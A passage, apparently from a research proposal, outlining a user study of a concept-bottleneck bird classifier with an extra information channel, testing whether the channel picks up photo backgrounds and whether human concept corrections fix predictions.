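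People would then correct up to five concepts per photograph, and the researchers would count how many wrong predictions each person fixed and how many correct ones they made wrong. With a linear final predictor, the screen could also show how much of a species' lead over the others came from the concepts and how much from the channel. If the channel had learned the backgrounds, the model with the channel should do worst on the reshuffled photographs, and correcting the bird's features might not fix its predictions. The argument for allowing extra information would be the stronger one if people using the two-part model still identified more birds correctly, and if seeing a large share from the channel helped them recognize which predictions to doubt.
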